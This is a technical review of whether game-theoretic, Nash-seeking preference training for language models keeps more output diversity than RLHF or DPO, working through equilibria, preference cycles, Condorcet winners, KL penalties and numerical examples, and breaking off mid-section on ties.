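# Does Nash-seeking preference training preserve output diversity? The experimental evidence

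## Preference training as a game, and what output diversity means

Preference training is a late stage in making a language model. The model can already write fluent text and follow instructions, and developers use comparisons to change which responses it favors. A person, or another model standing in for one, compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. After many thousands of such choices, an algorithm raises the probability of the kind of response that judges pick. Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response, and the answer a user sees is one draw from this distribution, which researchers call a policy. The model that preference training starts from is the reference policy, written μ. It has usually already learned to imitate good demonstrations, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

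Most preference training maximizes a score. Since 2023, a smaller group of methods has used game theory to aim for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time in head-to-head comparisons. Some proponents expect such a policy to keep producing several good answers where score maximization would settle on one.

### Maximizing a learned reward

The standard recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out, developers first fit a reward model, a network that gives each response y to a prompt x a single number r(x, y). They usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, under which score differences fix every preference probability:

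P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A lead of one point means judges prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and a lead of two points means 88%. If A leads B by one point and B leads C by one, judges must prefer A to C 88% of the time, so the scores can't represent an overall preference for C over A.

A reinforcement-learning algorithm then searches for the policy with the best average score. The usual choice is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples responses, scores them and shifts probability toward the high scorers in small steps. The objective includes a cost for drifting away from the starting point:

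maximize over π: E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ μ)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average over π's responses of the log-ratio of π's probability to μ's. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they differ more, and β sets how heavily it is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues justify this penalty on the grounds that the reward model is reliable only on text like that of the reference policy, and that without the penalty the policy may collapse onto single high-reward answers.

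Direct preference optimization (DPO), which the same paper introduced, reaches for the same optimum without a separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, in which π(y|x) is proportional to μ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). (With a weak penalty, as Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, point out, the exponential turns even a small gap in reward into a large gap in probability.) Turned around, the formula expresses the reward through the ratio of π to μ, so developers can train the policy directly on pairs of a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ by minimizing

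−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x) / μ(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / μ(y⁻|x)] )

In its original form DPO needs only a fixed dataset of pairs, with no sampling from the model during training. It still assumes Bradley-Terry.

### The preference game

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) replaces the score with a preference model that takes two responses and estimates P(y beats y′), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′ for the given prompt. The only condition is that P(y beats y′) and P(y′ beats y) add up to one. Such a model can represent cyclic preferences, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. These cycles can arise in a population even if every individual ranks the options consistently, but how often they occur in practice is unsettled.

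The comparison extends from responses to policies. Draw a prompt, draw one response from each policy, ask the preference model which is better, and average: the result is P(π beats π′). Training then becomes a contest between two players who each choose a policy:

max over π, min over π′ of P(π beats π′)

One player receives P(π beats π′) and the other receives P(π′ beats π). These payoffs always sum to one, so the game is constant-sum. It is also symmetric, because both players choose from the same set of policies under the same rules. Any policy scores one half against itself, and the best result that either player can guarantee is one half. A policy that guarantees one half against every opponent is a Nash policy. When both players use it, neither can do better by switching, which is the usual definition of a Nash equilibrium. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*,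 also give the older names for a Nash policy, the minimax winner and the von Neumann winner.

This definition does not refer to variety. A Nash policy may put all its probability on one response or spread it over several. It must spread it when three responses beat one another in a circle, because any single response would lose to another. An equilibrium that spreads probability over several responses is called mixed. There may also be more than one Nash policy. If judges split evenly on every pair of responses, all policies tie, so the most repetitive is as much a Nash policy as the most varied. This contradicts the statement in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) that the equilibrium of such a game is unique.

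Uniqueness does hold once the game includes a KL penalty. In the version that Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, use, each player pays τ times the divergence of its own policy from μ:

P(π beats π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ μ) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ μ)

The penalty slightly weakens the guarantee. A rival that has moved further from μ than the equilibrium policy may win more than half the time, but its win rate can exceed one half by at most τ times the extra distance. Zhang and colleagues therefore claim the one-half guarantee only where the KL terms are negligible.

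### The methods

Nash-seeking methods differ first in which version of the game they try to solve. Nash-MD (Munos and colleagues, 2023) tries to solve the penalized game by training the policy against a blend of itself and the reference policy. INPO, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in July 2024, has the same aim but learns from pairs of the current policy's own responses, which avoids estimating a win rate for each response. Tang, Yoon and colleagues noticed that most self-play methods had no explicit penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Their 2025 method, RSPO, adds a penalty of the developer's choice to an existing self-play loss.

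DNO, SPPO and MPO, all from 2024, aim to solve the game without a penalty. DNO (Rosset and colleagues) uses a response's win rate against samples from the current policy as its reward, and fits the policy to differences in that reward. SPPO, from *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, starts from the same kind of win rate but fits the probability of each response separately, with a squared-error loss. MPO (Wang and colleagues) solves a series of penalized games, resetting the reference policy to the latest solution each time, so that the solutions approach an equilibrium of the unpenalized game. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026), Nan, Li and colleagues argue that earlier iterative methods explore too little, and propose one that explores deliberately.

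In practice, Nash-seeking training differs less from DPO than the theory suggests. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, re-implemented the practical version of DNO and described it as an iterative, on-policy form of DPO. Each round samples fresh responses, has an annotator rate them alongside a response from a stronger model, keeps the pairs whose ratings are far apart, and applies the DPO loss to them. This procedure lacks the convergence guarantees of theoretical DNO. If a model trained this way produced unusually varied outputs, the way developers gathered the pairs could explain this as easily as anything to do with equilibria.

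Developers have judged these methods mostly by win rate. Zhang and colleagues, for example, report that INPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 42.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0. In this benchmark, a judge model compares a system's responses with those of a fixed opponent, and a statistical correction removes the advantage of longer answers. The win rate requires only one response per prompt, so it doesn't measure how much a system's responses to the same prompt vary.

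### Three things called diversity

Per-prompt diversity is how much a model's responses to the same prompt differ from one another, for example sixteen summaries of the same news story. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) measures it by sampling a set of responses for each prompt, scoring the variety within each set, and averaging over prompts. The paper defines across-prompt diversity as the variety in a pool of one response from each set. Low across-prompt diversity suggests that the model writes similar text whatever the prompt.

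Other authors use "diversity" to mean the fair representation of people who disagree. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms. A model is Overton-pluralistic if it presents the whole range of reasonable answers, steerably pluralistic if it can faithfully adopt a given perspective on request, and distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as a reference population would.

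A model can easily have some of these properties and lack others. Suppose 60% of a town's residents want to close its main street to cars. Asked whether the town should do so, one model argues for closure every time, but with new arguments, a new tone and a new format in each sample. Its per-prompt diversity is high, but its answers never include the view of the other 40%. A second model answers the question with the same paragraph every time, word for word, setting out both positions and the 60–40 split. Its per-prompt diversity is zero, yet it satisfies the Overton definition, which allows one response to cover the whole range. Its across-prompt diversity can also be high, because it may well give quite different answers to different questions.

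A model that matches the distribution of views in a divided population has to vary its answers from sample to sample, so distributional pluralism implies per-prompt diversity on contested questions. Per-prompt diversity also tends to increase across-prompt diversity, since the pool of outputs across prompts combines the outputs for each prompt. However, across-prompt diversity does not imply per-prompt diversity, and Kirk and colleagues found a real example. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts and drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. On measures of wording and meaning, RLHF with PPO produced far less per-prompt diversity than supervised fine-tuning, while the gap in across-prompt diversity was much smaller. A measure of logical contradiction between outputs showed no meaningful difference, either per prompt or across prompts.

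Dierking and colleagues distinguish a model's default answers from its steerability, which is its ability to argue another side when told to. They stress that a model can have a narrow default and remain fully steerable. Sampling repeatedly from one neutral prompt would not measure that ability.

The distinction matters because the case for Nash policies often starts from representation, while the experiments usually measure something else. Munos and colleagues present the Nash policy as a better match for the diversity of human preferences. Tang and colleagues, testing RSPO, report self-BLEU, the average word-sequence overlap of each response with the others in its set. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) connects the two by arguing that RLHF and DPO overrepresent the majority where preferences conflict, and that this can affect a choice between two words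 as well as a choice between two opinions. The argument is plausible, but it concerns optimal policies, and more varied wording does not by itself make a model fairer. The discussion below concerns per-prompt diversity.

### What a fair comparison has to hold equal

Do Nash-seeking methods leave more per-prompt diversity than PPO or DPO when the trained models are equally good and equally far from the reference policy? Both conditions are needed because a model can also look more diverse if it is worse or has stayed closer to the reference policy.

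Diversity scores need to be read alongside quality because bad answers are varied. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks from the openly released Olmo 3 models across their training stages. On tasks with checkable answers, they measured how much of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When they counted only correct responses, about 83% of the loss remained on IFEval, a test of following formatting instructions, but only 38% remained on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. A method that leaves more errors could therefore score as more diverse without giving users any more good answers.

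The same study shows why preference-training methods should be compared using the same starting model and the same data. Two lines of Olmo 3 went through the same sequence of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, but on different data. In the line trained to reason step by step, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's semantic diversity and DPO removed another 4 percentage points. In the general instruction-following line, supervised fine-tuning removed 38% and DPO another 23 points. An estimate of how much diversity DPO removes would therefore differ greatly depending on which line was measured.

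Distance from the reference policy is the easiest condition to overlook. A policy that has barely moved keeps nearly all its original variety, whatever its objective. Methods with the same penalty setting can still move different distances, because the penalties may refer to different models. Ordinary DPO measures departure from one fixed reference. Practical DNO resets the reference to the current policy at every round, as Tsai and colleagues note, so short steps can add up. Tang and colleagues warn that SPPO can also drift far from μ over several iterations. A fair comparison therefore has to measure how far each finished model has diverged from the common starting point.

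## The view that a Nash policy keeps varied answers

Proponents of Nash-seeking training point out that reward maximization without a KL penalty settles on the top-scoring answer however divided people are, whereas a Nash policy has to mix answers whenever each one loses to some other. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, therefore present Nash learning as a way to preserve minority preferences without explicit regularization (an added term that rewards variety or discourages change).

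Voting theorists call the unpenalized Nash policy a maximal lottery, and Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe another of its advantages in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*. Adding a copy of an existing alternative splits that alternative's probability between the copies and changes nothing else, so an answer can't take probability from other answers by appearing in a hundred paraphrases. But the equilibrium fixes only the total probability of equally good paraphrases, not the split among them, so a Nash policy can use the same wording every time.

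### An example with three types of people

Munos and colleagues argue for this view with an example of three responses and three types of people. Each type has a firm preference within one pair of responses and is equally likely to choose either response in the other two pairs.

| Type | Share of population | Share at ε = 0.03 | Firm preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 − ε | 30.3% | y₂ over y₁ |
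| 2 | 1/3 + ε/2 | 34.8% | y₁ over y₃ |
| 3 | 1/3 + ε/2 | 34.8% | y₃ over y₂ |

The number ε measures how far the population departs from an even three-way split. Type 1 always picks y₂ over y₁, and everyone else does so half the time. The same reasoning covers the other two pairs:

P(y₂ beats y₁) = (1/3 − ε) + ½(2/3 + ε) = 2/3 − ε/2

P(y₁ beats y₃) = (1/3 + ε/2) + ½(2/3 − ε/2) = 2/3 + ε/4

P(y₃ beats y₂) = 2/3 + ε/4

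At ε = 0.03 these probabilities are 65.2%, 67.4% and 67.4%. Each response beats one of the others and loses to the third, although no individual has cyclic preferences.

To find the Nash policy, write p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the probabilities it gives the three responses. It must score exactly one half against each of them. Against y₁, it gains when it draws y₂ and loses when it draws y₃, and the two must cancel:

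p₂(1/6 − ε/2) = p₃(1/6 + ε/4)

Against y₃, the policy gains with y₁ and loses with y₂ by the same margin, so p₁ = p₂. The probabilities add up to one, so the solution is (1/3 + ε/2, 1/3 + ε/2, 1/3 − ε). At ε = 0.03, the policy outputs y₁ and y₂ 34.8% of the time each, and y₃ 30.3% of the time.

A reward model trained on the same population, with equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, ranks responses by their average win rate against the other two. These averages are 1/2 + 3ε/8 for y₁, 1/2 for y₃ and 1/2 − 3ε/8 for y₂. At ε = 0.03 they are 51.1%, 50% and 48.9%, and the fitted score of y₁ is only about 0.03 points above that of y₃. A policy that maximizes this score without a penalty still produces y₁ every time. At ε = −0.03 the order reverses and the policy produces y₂ every time. The Nash policy barely changes, giving y₁ and y₂ probabilities of 31.8% each and y₃ 36.3%. Munos and colleagues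 count both the spread and this stability in favor of the Nash policy.

The example is better evidence that the Nash policy keeps varied answers than that it represents the population. Each type favors one of the three responses, but the policy does not produce each response in proportion to the people who favor it. At ε = 0.3, type 1 is 3.3% of the population, and types 2 and 3 are 48.3% each. The Nash policy produces y₂, the favorite of type 1, 48.3% of the time, and y₃, the favorite of type 3, 3.3% of the time. In a three-way cycle, a response's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two responses and does not depend directly on how many people like that response best.

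### Mixing over the top set

*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to any number of responses using the Smith set. This is the smallest non-empty group of responses in which every member beats every response outside the group. One response beats another if people prefer it more than half the time. In the example above, all three responses belong to the Smith set, and a fourth response that lost to each of them would be outside it.

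A method is Smith-consistent if its Nash policies never put probability outside this set. Shi and colleagues consider games in which the payoff is some function Ψ of the preference probability, and they assume that Ψ is continuous at 1/2 and that no two responses tie exactly. Such a game is Smith-consistent if and only if

Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for all t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2

Every game that meets these conditions also has a mixed Nash policy whenever the Smith set has more than one member. Both the ordinary preference game, where Ψ(t) = t, and the log-odds game, where Ψ(t) = log[t/(1 − t)], meet the conditions. The log-odds game reduces to the usual reward objective when the Bradley-Terry model holds. The guarantee of a mixed policy applies to the equilibrium of the game without a KL penalty, and it does not show that training reaches that equilibrium.

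But a mixed policy need not be very varied. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 51% of the time, and C beats A 51% of the time. By the margin rule above, the Nash policy gives C with probability 95% and A and B with probability 2.4% each. Sixteen samples would all be C about 46% of the time. The policy also doesn't have to use the whole Smith set. Liu and colleagues construct a set of four responses in which the only Nash policy divides its probability equally among three and never gives the fourth.

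Shi and colleagues also ask whether a game can reproduce preference proportions exactly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, their target policy gives each response with probability proportional to exp(r). If 51% of people prefer y₁ to y₂, the target policy gives y₁ 51% of the time and y₂ 49% of the time, whereas the ordinary Nash policy always gives y₁. They prove that no practical choice of payoff makes the target the only Nash policy for every possible target. The proof covers payoffs that are constant when a response is compared with itself and, for two different responses, are a smooth function of the ratio of their target probabilities. The function must be the same for every pair and for any number of responses.

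When such an equilibrium is unique, every opposing response must earn the same payoff against it, and the proof shows that no smooth function of the ratios can satisfy this for all targets at once. A payoff that includes the total number of possible responses can make the target a Nash policy, but for a language model that number is enormous and unknown. Shi and colleagues note that Xiao and colleagues had already achieved an exact match in 2024 by modifying the RLHF objective. A score-based method can therefore meet a criterion that these games can't.

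### When one response beats all the others

A Nash policy does not mix responses if there is a Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other. Suppose a policy gives the winner with probability q and something else the rest of the time. Against an opponent that always gives the winner, it scores one half when it also gives the winner and less than one half otherwise. Its average is below one half unless q = 1, so the only Nash policy gives the winner every time. Liu and colleagues also prove the converse, that without ties, an equilibrium on a single response exists only if there is a Condorcet winner.

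In the town where 60% of residents want to close the main street to cars, arguing for closure is the Condorcet winner over arguing against it, provided that residents prefer the answer they agree with. The Nash policy therefore always argues for closure, and the other 40% never get the answer they prefer. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) gives an example of how much this depends on the available options. When two out of three voters prefer a₁ to a₂ and there are no other options, the maximal lottery always picks a₁. If a third option, a₃, beats a₁ and loses to a₂, the lottery picks each option with probability one third, so the probability of a₂ rises from zero to one third without any voter changing their mind about a₁ and a₂.

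If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the highest-scoring response is a Condorcet winner. Unpenalized reward maximization and Nash learning then both settle on it, so Nash learning loses its supposed advantage. When preferences don't follow the model, the two methods can settle on different responses. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two labelers rank y₁ > y₂ > y₃ and three rank y₃ > y₁ > y₂. The Nash policy always gives y₃, which beats each of the others by three votes to two. Reward maximization always gives y₁, which has the best average rank and is everyone's first or second choice. Either choice is defensible, but neither method produces variety. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a simulation with the same five rankings in which each method put nearly all its probability on the predicted response.

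Condorcet winners also weaken the claim that Nash policies are stable. Khalaf and colleagues give a hypothetical example with three models and two groups of users. English speakers prefer model 1 to both others and model 2 to model 3, each with 80% probability. Spanish speakers agree except that 80% of them prefer model 3 to model 1, which creates a cycle. If English speakers are 51% of the population, model 1 is the Condorcet winner and the lottery always picks it. If they are 49%, the preference matrices imply a lottery of roughly 49.5% for model 1, 1% for model 2 and 49.5% for model 3, so a two-point shift in the population moves about half the probability. The smooth behavior that Munos and colleagues describe holds while the cycle persists, but not when a majority preference flips.

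A Nash policy can be deterministic even when some responses form a cycle. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses. The first beats the second 51% of the time, the second beats the third 51% of the time, and the third beats the first 54% of the time. The fourth beats these three 53%, 52% and 51% of the time respectively. The first three form a cycle, but the fourth is a Condorcet winner, so the Nash policy always gives the fourth. Evidence of cycles therefore shows that the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, but it doesn't show that a Nash policy would give varied answers. If there are no ties and no Condorcet winner, however, there must be a cycle.

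### How likely a missing winner is

Liu and colleagues argue that cycles are nearly inevitable and Condorcet winners rare. With three responses, where a cycle and a missing winner amount to the same thing, they drew random shares for the six possible rankings and found a cycle in about 6% of populations. Their main theorems let the number of responses n grow while the number of labelers m, at least three, stays fixed. The probability of at least one cycle then approaches one exponentially fast. The probability of a Condorcet winner falls towards zero, at a rate of roughly

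n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉)

where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m, rounded up. This is about 1/√n for three labelers and 1/n for any even number.

The theorems assume that each labeler draws a ranking independently from a Luce model. Every response has a positive weight, and a labeler builds the ranking from the top down, drawing each next response from those remaining with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay within fixed bounds as n grows, so one response may be a clear favorite, but its weight can't grow without limit relative to the others. Liu and colleagues also let some labelers have arbitrary rankings, and the probability of a winner still approaches zero as long as the labelers who follow the model are a clear enough majority.

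However, these results are weak evidence about a large population. In a Luce model, a randomly chosen labeler ranks response i above response j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), where λᵢ is the weight of response i. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with the logarithm of the weight as the score. The population as a whole has no cycles, and the response with the greatest weight is a Condorcet winner. The cycles in the theorems come from having a small panel judge an ever-larger set of responses. They are real if the panel's own votes are the target. But a preference model is supposed to describe the whole population, and under a Luce model a perfect one would make the Nash policy deterministic. Whether Nash policies commonly mix responses therefore depends on how people actually disagree.

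### Cycles in measured preferences

Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, any preference cycle longer than three contains a cycle of three, so researchers can look for cycles by checking triples. There is little evidence of cycles in human preferences. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, cites reports of intransitive patterns in psychology and e-sports. For text, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that there is no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences.

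The largest collections of human votes come from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers. *Ranking Unraveled* (2024) took triples of models in which the first beat the second and the second beat the third, and checked whether a Bradley-Terry ranking kept that order. It did in 77.29% of cases on the Arena data. A fitted ranking can misplace models even when their results are consistent, so the remaining 23% does not measure how often cycles occur. Khalaf and colleagues computed the maximal lottery for LMArena votes pooled across languages, and it put all its probability on one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They got a mixture of four models only when they changed the objective to the worst win rate across four language groups. This evidence is indirect, because a contest between models averages over many prompts, while a Nash policy mixes over responses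 to one prompt.

More direct counts come from studies of language models acting as judges. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had a judge compare every pair of three models' answers to each AlpacaEval instruction, twice in each order. They did this for four sets of three models. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested Llama 3 judges on responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and also varied the order. The study of judgment distributions measured GPT-4o's labels on Nectar, another public preference dataset. The studies define a violation slightly differently, so their rates are only roughly comparable.

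| Source | Judge | Data | Intransitive cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | AlpacaEval | 4.0–8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | AlpacaEval | 20.9–22.9% |
| *Pairwise or Pointwise?* | Llama 3 8B | UltraFeedback | 10.8% |
| *Pairwise or Pointwise?* | Llama 3 70B | UltraFeedback | 7.6% |
| *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* | GPT-4o | Nectar | 2.0% |

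In each of these studies, the stronger judge was less intransitive. All the judges are old by the standards of late 2026, so current ones may produce fewer cycles. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, Xu and colleagues found the highest rate of intransitivity among three models of similar quality. When they averaged its preferences over all instructions, they found no cycles among 20 models. Averaging can therefore hide cycles on individual prompts, which is a reason not to treat the LMArena result as evidence that individual prompts have Condorcet winners.

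None of these studies measures how often a prompt lacks a Condorcet winner. An intransitive triple rules out a winner when there are only three candidate responses, but with more candidates, all three responses in the triple may lose to a winner outside it. Because a policy can produce a vast number of responses to one prompt, a 5% rate of intransitive triples is compatible with a Nash policy that almost always mixes and with one that almost never does.

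Even the rate of cycles among triples is mostly missing for the specialized preference models that developers use in training. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tests a preference model on cyclic data, but it constructs the cycles artificially. It takes UltraFeedback responses with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and switches the criterion from pair to pair until the preferences form a loop. The resulting test sets, of 216 to 363 cases each, can show whether a model can learn cycles, but not how often cycles occur. There appears to be no published rate for PairRM, the small pairwise ranking model used as the judge in SPPO.

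Shi and colleagues warn that several preference models used in practice, including PairRM, do not guarantee that P(y beats y′) and P(y′ beats y) add up to one. If they don't, training may fail to be Smith-consistent even if it finds the equilibrium. Averaging the model's verdicts over both orders, as Xu and colleagues did with their judges, would make the two probabilities add up to one.

### People or noise

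A learned model's cycles may reflect real disagreement, or they may be errors. *ELSPR* (2025) treats them as errors and filters inconsistent judgments out of the data used to train judges. The figures for GPT-3.5-Turbo support this reading. A judge that flipped a coin for each of the three pairs would produce a cycle 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate is close to that, at 21–23%. Xu and colleagues also found that the order of the responses affected at least one of its three verdicts on more than 96% of instructions.

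Order effects do not explain all of the cycles, since GPT-4-Turbo still produced some on instructions where swapping the responses never changed its preference. Xu and colleagues suggest that it applies different hidden criteria to different pairs. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers a related explanation, in which a model draws on several preference orderings, each coherent, and cycles appear only when the orderings are combined. This would resemble disagreement in a human population, but the judge's orderings need not match the views of any actual group of people.

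A Nash policy must mix over a cycle whether the cycle comes from disagreement among people or from errors in the preference model, so its origin makes no difference to output variety alone. Noise in comparisons between similarly good responses could even be a major source of mixing. If a preference model's choices between ten equally good responses were as random as coin flips, there would be a Condorcet winner only 2% of the time. The Nash policy would then usually spread its probability over several good answers. Users might welcome that variety, but it would not come from disagreement among people, and a more accurate preference model could remove it.

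Distinguishing disagreement from noise requires many votes from different people on the same three responses. A cycle that reflects real disagreement should reappear with a new panel, while one caused by chance usually would not. Asking the same AI judge again is not enough, because the judge will repeat any fixed bias. Toyoda adds that failing to detect cycles is not evidence that preferences are transitive, and proposes a test that assumes they are not transitive unless the data rule out a violation. Toyoda's simulations used between 100 and 900 votes per pair.

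## The view that the penalty, not the equilibrium, keeps variety

The case for mixed equilibria concerns games without a KL penalty. Most preference training has one, and the overview *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) still includes it in the definition of Nash learning. On the rival view, the variety comes from this penalty. It makes both solutions random, whether or not preferences form a cycle, and a Nash policy may look more varied only because its penalty is effectively stronger.

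### The two penalized solutions

Take a single prompt. Penalized reward maximization chooses probabilities π(y) that add up to one and maximize

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/μ(y)]

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which enforces the condition that the probabilities add up to one. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

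r(y) − β(log[π(y)/μ(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Since β and λ are the same for every response, rearranging gives the formula on which DPO is built:

π(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The penalized game has a similar solution. If the opponent's policy π′ is fixed, the first player maximizes

Σ π(y) P(y beats π′) − τ Σ π(y) log[π(y)/μ(y)]

plus a term that the first player can't affect. This is the previous problem with a win rate in place of the reward, so the best reply is proportional to μ(y) · exp(P(y beats π′)/τ). At the equilibrium both players use the same policy, which must therefore be the best reply to itself:

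π(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp(P(y beats π)/τ)

Because π appears on both sides, this condition has to be solved for π rather than evaluated directly. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) identifies its only solution as a quantal response equilibrium, a game theory concept in which players choose better options more often but do not always choose the best.

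Both solutions multiply μ(y) by a positive number, so every response that the reference policy can produce keeps some probability, even if there is a Condorcet winner. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from a similar result that the penalty prevents collapse. That conclusion is too strong, because a positive probability can be as small as one in a trillion. How much variety remains depends on the coefficient and the size of the payoffs.

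### A case with two responses

Suppose μ produces A half the time and B half the time, and 80% of people prefer A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's reward exceeds B's by log(0.8/0.2) = log 4, or about 1.39. Reward maximization therefore gives odds of 4^(1/β) to 1 for A over B.

Let q be the probability that the Nash policy outputs A. Against this policy, A wins with probability 0.5q + 0.8(1 − q), and B wins with probability 0.2q + 0.5(1 − q). The difference is 0.3 for every q, so the policy's odds of A over B are exp(0.3/τ).

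| Solution | Coefficient | Probability of A | KL from μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | τ = 0.1 | 95.3% | 0.50 |
| Reward maximization | β = 0.1 | over 99.9999% | 0.69 |
| Reward maximization | β = 0.462 | 95.3% | 0.50 |

With both penalty coefficients at 0.1, the Nash policy produces B about once in 21 samples and the reward maximizer about once in a million. This gap comes from the scale of the payoffs rather than from the game, since raising the reward maximizer's coefficient β to 0.462 makes the two policies identical. The reward objective uses payoffs in log-odds and the Nash objective uses win probabilities, so the same coefficient has a different effect in each. For close preferences, a Nash coefficient of τ has about the same effect as a reward coefficient of 4τ.

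*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that with two responses, the equilibrium of the penalized game is a solution of online DPO (DPO trained on fresh samples from the current policy) only if preferences are even. The theorem compares the objectives at the same coefficient. This limits what follows from it, because changing the coefficient removes the difference in the example above.

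Munos and colleagues tried several penalty coefficients for each method in their summarization experiment and selected 0.05 for RLHF and 0.008 for Nash learning. In the two-response setting, with rewards left on their fitted scale, these coefficients would make the Nash policy less varied than the RLHF policy whenever the preference is weaker than about 94%. If 60% of people preferred A, for example, Nash learning would produce A 99.9996% of the time and RLHF 99.97%.

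### Matching the distance moved

A fair test therefore has to match measured KL rather than penalty coefficients. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) support this in *Distortion of AI Alignment* by proving that a policy that solves the KL-penalized problem for either RLHF or Nash learning also solves the corresponding problem with a hard limit on KL, if the limit equals the KL that the policy reached. They use such limits to compare the two methods on equal terms.

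Matching KL is also practical. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first work to apply RLHF to language models set a target KL and adjusted β during training, raising it when the policy had moved too far and lowering it when the policy had moved too little. A similar controller could give a Nash-seeking method and a reward-based method the same target. Researchers can also isolate the penalty's effect by keeping the game and changing the penalty, as Tang and colleagues did with RSPO.

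Methods without an explicit penalty need the same check, because stopping early can have the same effect as a penalty. Suppose each update multiplies a response's probability by exp(η · P(y beats π)), where η is the step size, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. In the two-response case, T updates from μ give A odds of exp(0.3ηT), the same odds as under the penalized Nash policy with τ = 1/(ηT). After ten updates with η = 1, A would have a probability of 95.3%, whereas the unpenalized Nash policy always produces A.

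### Bounded and unbounded payoffs

Preference probabilities can't exceed one, which limits how far the game's payoffs can shift the policy. The win rates of two responses against the same policy differ by less than one, so training can change the ratio of their probabilities by at most a factor of exp(1/τ). With only two responses, the limit is exp(1/(2τ)), or about 148 at τ = 0.1, so B in the example would keep at least 0.67% of the probability even if everyone preferred A.

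Bradley-Terry rewards have no such limit, because the gap between two rewards, log[P/(1 − P)], grows without bound as P approaches one. If 99% of people preferred A, reward maximization at β = 0.1 would give odds of 99^10, or about 10^20 to one. If A won every comparison in a dataset containing only A and B, the best-fitting gap would be infinite, and the policy would be deterministic for any finite β. Calandriello and colleagues describe a related problem in DPO, which can settle on deterministic answers despite its nominal penalty because it has no separately learned reward model to moderate the fit.

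This protection comes from the payoff and does not require a game. Identity preference optimization (IPO) maximizes the win rate against a fixed opponent policy, with a KL penalty. Its solution otherwise has the same form as the penalized Nash condition, so it has the same limit on the tilt. In the two-response case, A's advantage is 0.3 against any opponent, so IPO and Nash learning give the same policy at the same τ. With three or more responses, the choice of opponent can change the policy. Calandriello and colleagues show that if IPO instead compares pairs of samples from the current policy, its solution becomes the penalized Nash equilibrium.

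The limit is also loose when τ is small. At τ = 0.008, the value Munos and colleagues selected, it would allow two responses that started out equally likely to reach odds of about 10^27 to one.

A bounded payoff also doesn't necessarily keep variety where people disagree most. For example, suppose two equally common prompts each have two responses that start at 50%. On the first prompt, 60% of people prefer A, and on the second, 99% do. At τ = 0.1, the Nash policy produces A 73% of the time on the first prompt and 99.3% on the second. Reward maximization reaches the same average KL at β ≈ 0.53, where it produces A 68% and 99.98% of the time. Nash learning therefore leaves less variety than reward maximization where people are divided and more where they almost agree. A comparison that matches only the average KL could miss this, so researchers should also compare KL on each prompt.

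### Ties

Two responses tie if judges split evenly between them and both have the same win rate against every other response. Their win rates against any policy are then equal, and the exponential factors in the Nash condition cancel:

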